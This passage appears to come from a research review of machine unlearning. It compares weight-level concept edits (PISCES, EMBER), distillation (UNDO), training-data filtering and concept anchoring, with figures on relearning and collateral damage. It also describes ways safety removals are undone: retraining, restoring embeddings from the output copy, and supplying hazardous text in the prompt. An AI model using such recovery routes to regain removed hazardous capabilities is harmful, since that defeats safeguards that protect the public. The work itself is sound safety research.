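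With this term, scores on questions with the answer in the prompt rose to at least 0.95 for all three modified methods. RMU's score in Gemma rose from 0 to 0.99, while its score without the answer in the prompt stayed at about 0.01. But NPO's score without the answer also rose, from 0.19 to 0.25 in Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 in Qwen3 8B.

In another example, the modified RMU model could put together an author's full name from a prompt that gave the first, middle and last names separately. This is closer to Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example, because the prompt described the answer instead of stating it. But this was a single question, and the model had to combine only three names.

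Peng, Afshar and colleagues limit their argument to harmless but protected material, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a user's own records. Someone who pastes their own records into a prompt presumably wants the model to read them. Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with dangerous capabilities, for which a model's failure to use supplied information might be welcome. The two positions are compatible, but they call for different edits. Adding the third term to a method for removing hazardous knowledge would again let the model use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which is the risk Shumailov and colleagues warn about.

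## What does lasting removal take, and what else does it remove?

Most unlearning methods train a model against the unwanted material without first finding which weights store it, and brief retraining often brings the material back. Editing exactly the weights that store the material might have a more lasting effect, and features offer a way to find them.

### Editing the weights that carry a concept

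Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version of this edit PISCES. They used it on eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. PISCES finds a concept's features by the words they promote, not by the texts that activate them. For the culture of Greece, the steps were:

1. Choose a few words typical of Wikipedia's article on the subject ("Greek", "Greece" and "Athens"), then add close variants such as "Athenian".
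2. Compare each SAE feature's direction with the model's vocabulary to see which words it makes more or less likely. Shortlist the features whose words overlap enough with the chosen ones.
3. Check the shortlist by hand. A feature that promoted "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece" stayed. One that promoted "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Greece" went, since it seems to represent nationalities in general.
4. Split every MLP neuron's output weights into features. Select the neurons in which a chosen feature reaches a set share of its greatest strength in any neuron.
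5. In those neurons, replace the feature's strength with −μ times that greatest strength, then rebuild the weights and put them back.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of μ from 4 to 50. Even the smallest value pushes against the concept four times as hard as any single neuron had pushed towards it.

They then asked 50 open questions about each concept, and others about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. Finally, they retrained each edited model on text about the concept, with sentences that seemed to answer the questions removed. The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's. ELM trains a small add-on that changes the model's output, and MEMIT edits individual facts.

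| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 100.8% |

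In Llama, PISCES and RMU were almost equal until retraining, which restored nearly everything RMU had removed but much less of what PISCES had removed. In Gemma, MEMIT's erasure lasted as well as that of PISCES, but MEMIT ruined the model's performance on similar topics. PISCES is therefore progress, though half to two-thirds of the original score still came back. The model may have inferred some of this from hints in the retraining text, but most of it was probably still in the weights. Results also varied widely between concepts. In Gemma, retraining raised the score for gambling from 10% to only 27%, but raised the score for golf from 4% to 77%.

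When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, the edited Gemma replied that on a pool table the ball goes into the "pocket". When asked for Ireland's best-selling rock band, it named the Beatles, who are from the UK. People with semantic dementia make similar errors, such as calling a zebra a horse. The model seems to have lost what distinguishes golf from other games and kept what they share, although pushing it hard away from "golf" could also make it give the nearest alternative.

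PISCES can only remove what the SAE has features for. The uranium features in Gemma mostly represented nuclear topics in general, and the model kept 37% of its score on uranium after the edit. Across the eleven concepts, the remaining accuracy tended to be lower when the chosen features matched the concept better (a correlation of −0.72). Once an SAE exists, editing Gemma takes about a fifth of the computation that RMU needs, and adding more concepts takes almost no extra computation. This comparison excludes the large amount of computation needed to train an SAE for every layer.

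### A concept in the vocabulary

PISCES edits only the MLP layers. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a stored list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that embeddings hold part of a concept and that other methods fail to last because they leave it there. Their method, EMBER, writes each embedding as a sum of shared directions plus an error:

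e = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ + error

An SAE would do this badly, because a vocabulary is too small a sample to train one on. EMBER instead solves for the directions z and the weights y together, and allows each direction to contribute to only 1% of the tokens. It keeps a direction as a concept feature if its average weight on tokens found only in texts about the concept is more than twice its average weight on tokens found only in other texts, and if a language model agrees that its tokens match the concept. The edit subtracts those features' contributions:

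e′ = e − δ × (sum of the concept features' contributions)

With δ = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of "Harry" that the method attributes to Harry Potter. After the edit, Gemma could still identify Prince Harry. The edit never changed more than 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts with four-option questions, on which guessing scores 25% and the unedited Llama scored 84%. After erasure with two earlier methods, retraining brought Llama back to 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues' method. After erasure with EMBER and an edit that factorises the MLP layers in a similar way, retraining brought Llama to only 35%. Llama's accuracy above guessing after retraining was therefore 76% of its original level with RMU, 86% with CRISP and 17% with the combined edit.

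A smaller test on five concepts, repeated with five random seeds, separates the contributions:

| Edit to Llama | After the edit | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 41% | 53% |
| Factorised MLP edit | 45% | 54% |
| Factorised MLP edit with EMBER | 32% | 41% |
| RMU | 23% | 68% |
| RMU with EMBER | 23% | 45% |
| CRISP | 33% | 74% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26% | 50% |

Both edits in the RMU rows reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so no test of the answers could have distinguished them before retraining. The difference appeared only afterward. If a concept is in both the embeddings and the layers, each can help retraining restore the other. The redundancy prediction therefore implies that editing both should last longer than editing either alone.

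But the embeddings might provide access to the concept more than they store it. When Suslik and colleagues asked an edited Gemma who Hermione is, it generated a request for more context, with the explanation that "who is" is a very general question, as if the name were missing from the prompt. They expect that tokens in other languages would still provide access to the concept. They also note that Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output, but EMBER edits only the input copy, so anyone with the weights could restore it from the output copy.

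The strength of the edit is another complication. Suslik and colleagues tried values of δ up to 200, and the effect kept growing until about 50. At such strengths, EMBER does far more than subtract the concept's share of the token's embedding, and retraining has to reverse a large shift before the token is usable again. Random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits left Llama at 77%, compared with 46% for EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit also matters. A researcher could test how much knowledge survives in the layers by putting the original embeddings back into the edited model and asking the questions again.

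### Producing an answer and recognising one

PISCES looks much less thorough on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. Suslik and colleagues retested it on eight concepts, with settings tuned for open questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 11% on open questions, but only from 86% to 76% on questions with four options. Adding EMBER lowered the scores to 7% and 44%, respectively.

A model can name Draco Malfoy's father only if it ranks "Lucius" above every other word in its vocabulary. In a multiple-choice question, it only has to rank "Lucius" above three alternatives, and a weakened trace may be enough for that. The result depends on the alternatives offered, as in the patients' word-matching tests. Clues in the options may also explain some of the gap, as with the biology questions that Gemma 2B could answer from the options alone.

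### Copying an edited model into a fresh one

PISCES and EMBER both depend on finding the right features. Distillation avoids this search by training a new network only on the edited model's outputs. Information that remains in the edited model but no longer appears in its outputs should therefore not transfer to the new network.

Two models can give almost identical outputs and still differ greatly in what they retain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in the first experiment of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an ideal model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to imitate the ideal one until their outputs almost matched its own. When both were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster, while the new model was about as slow as the ideal one.

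In practice there is no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialized network. The distilled network also resisted relearning Korean, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen it. The same held when the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. This agrees with Kodama and colleagues' results on distilled toy networks, although they removed definitions rather than a language or a skill.

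A fresh start is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial one, called UNDO. It damages the edited weights before distillation repairs them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random weights

With α at 0 the network doesn't change, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made the removal last longer but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, but multiplication and division needed at least 0.55, possibly because they share more with the arithmetic the model had to keep.

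A student model can also inherit flaws from its teacher. RMU left the arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 7% on those it should have lost, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning less well than the other students. The method is less convincing on a real model. When used to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

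### Keeping a concept out of the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't know can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent the documents flagged in the final stage of training to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The stricter filter therefore discards a lot of harmless biology text, but neither version visibly lowered scores on tests of other knowledge.

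O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as earlier methods did. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in new directions. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. As in Kodama and colleagues' experiment, training on other material is a more informative test than training on the missing material.

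Running the filter takes less than 1% of the computation used for training, but changing the list of topics requires training a new model. The models tested were also small, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the hazardous-biology questions right. These results don't show whether filtering works as well for a larger model, which might infer more from the remaining data.

Filtering also fails the context standard. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. The filtered models had not learned certain facts, but they still had the concepts needed to understand them, such as virus, gene and infection. Adding circuit breaking blocked this use of the passage, but no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

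### Giving a concept its own place

A third option is to decide during training where a concept will be, so that nobody has to search for it later. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this with tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. They reserved the first number for red by adding a penalty to training:

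penalty = 1 − z·v

Here z is the compressed colour, with its length fixed at 1, and v is the direction chosen for red. The penalty is zero when the two coincide. It applied only to labelled examples of red, about 83 out of 96,064, so labelling took almost no effort.

Cutting the weights to and from that number destroyed red, raising its error from 0 to 0.33, about the error a random colour would give. It also destroyed cyan, red's opposite, probably because cyan lay at the other end of the same dimension. When Fraser and Wielopolski added penalties that pushed all colours away from red's dimension, only the labelled reds were drawn back, and cutting that dimension's weights removed red but left cyan intact.

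These figures come from the best of 60 training runs, chosen for both selectivity and accuracy, and selectivity varied considerably between runs. The experiment also provides little evidence so far about language models, in which later layers could recover the concept in another way. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest that even deleting red might leave a trace, because red inputs could produce unusually small numbers before the network rescales them.

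Even in the best run, removing red also damaged the colours closest to it. A colour's error grew with roughly the cube of its similarity to red. No edit could avoid this entirely, since a model that can produce every shade of orange right up to red has not really lost red.

### Why neighbouring concepts fall together

Suppose a network represents a cat and a tiger with three numbers, for what they share, what is special to cats and what is special to tigers:

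- cat: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- tiger: (0.8, 0, 0.6)

Projecting out the whole cat direction removes the cat completely but changes the tiger to (0.29, −0.38, 0.6), which has lost most of the shared part. Setting only the second number to zero leaves the tiger unchanged, but the cat becomes (0.8, 0, 0), which is still recognisably feline. Setting the first two numbers to zero removes the cat but makes the tiger no longer feline. Any edit to this representation that removes the cat's shared part by position or direction alone will also change the tiger.

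*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured such losses in Stable Diffusion. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the erased one. For ten erased objects, such as "cat", the table shows how often a classifier recognised the object itself, its synonyms ("kitten", "tabby") and things that look like it ("tiger", "cheetah").

| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects |
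|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE spared similar objects but removed the least, and Lu and colleagues found it among the easiest methods to reverse. The other four methods did about equal damage to similar objects, though some erased the target much more thoroughly. The trade-off was steeper for closely related objects. For targets like "goldfish", with neighbours such as guppies and koi, Receler cut the target to 4% and the neighbours from 92% to 37%, while MACE left the target at 14% and the neighbours at 67%.

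Shared features probably explain only part of the damage to other concepts. EraseBench also includes pairs that people mention together, such as the sun and the moon. For four of the five methods, erasing one member of a pair reduced recognition of the other by 18 to 31 percentage points, a loss similar to or greater than that for similar-looking objects. Many of these partners presumably resemble each other less than a cat resembles a tiger, so the methods may also damage links between words that often occur together. Saha and colleagues' results for preserved objects suggest that general harm to the model could add to both losses.

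A classifier can miss some of the damage, too. After UCE erased "cat", pictures of related animals scored 72 for freedom from visible defects, down from 88, according to a model trained on human judgements of images. In a comparison of 50 pairs of images, people also preferred the original model's pictures of concepts that UCE was supposed to keep.

The clearest evidence for the trade-off comes from trying to protect other concepts during erasure. Most erasure methods accept a list of things to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and listed unrelated things, such as houses and boats, pictures of similar animals remained distorted. Adding tigers and panthers to the list improved those pictures, but as the list grew, cats began to reappear. Shared features would explain this, since protecting a tiger's features also protects most of a cat's. The evidence consists mainly of example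 pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Do narrower features help?

A narrower edit can do less damage and still remove as much from the output. In Gemma, accuracy on the erased concept was almost the same after PISCES and ELM, but PISCES kept 84% of the score on similar topics and ELM kept 54%. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to RMU in Gemma, accuracy on the concept fell from 43% to 30% and accuracy on similar topics rose from 72% to 81%, possibly because RMU no longer had to change the layers so much. So some of the collateral damage from other methods comes from imprecise edits and can be avoided.

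Some damage to other knowledge is hard to avoid. The edit that held Llama to 35% after retraining also lowered its accuracy on open questions about similar topics from 79% to 56%. Editing more features doesn't necessarily make the edit narrower. For guns, PISCES edited 17 features that all clearly matched the concept, yet Gemma kept only 65% of its score on similar topics and 85% on general knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the loss of general knowledge to accumulated rebuilding errors.

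Narrow edits may also be easier to reverse. Across the eleven concepts that PISCES removed from Gemma, concepts tended to recover more after retraining when similar topics had kept more of their score, with a correlation of 0.43. That could easily be chance with so few concepts, and gambling is an exception, since its similar topics kept 89% of their score but it hardly recovered. Baseball fits the pattern better, since similar topics kept 94% of their score and baseball itself returned to 77%. An edit that spares other sports has to leave the model's knowledge of pitches, teams and scores in place, and retraining can use that knowledge to rebuild baseball.
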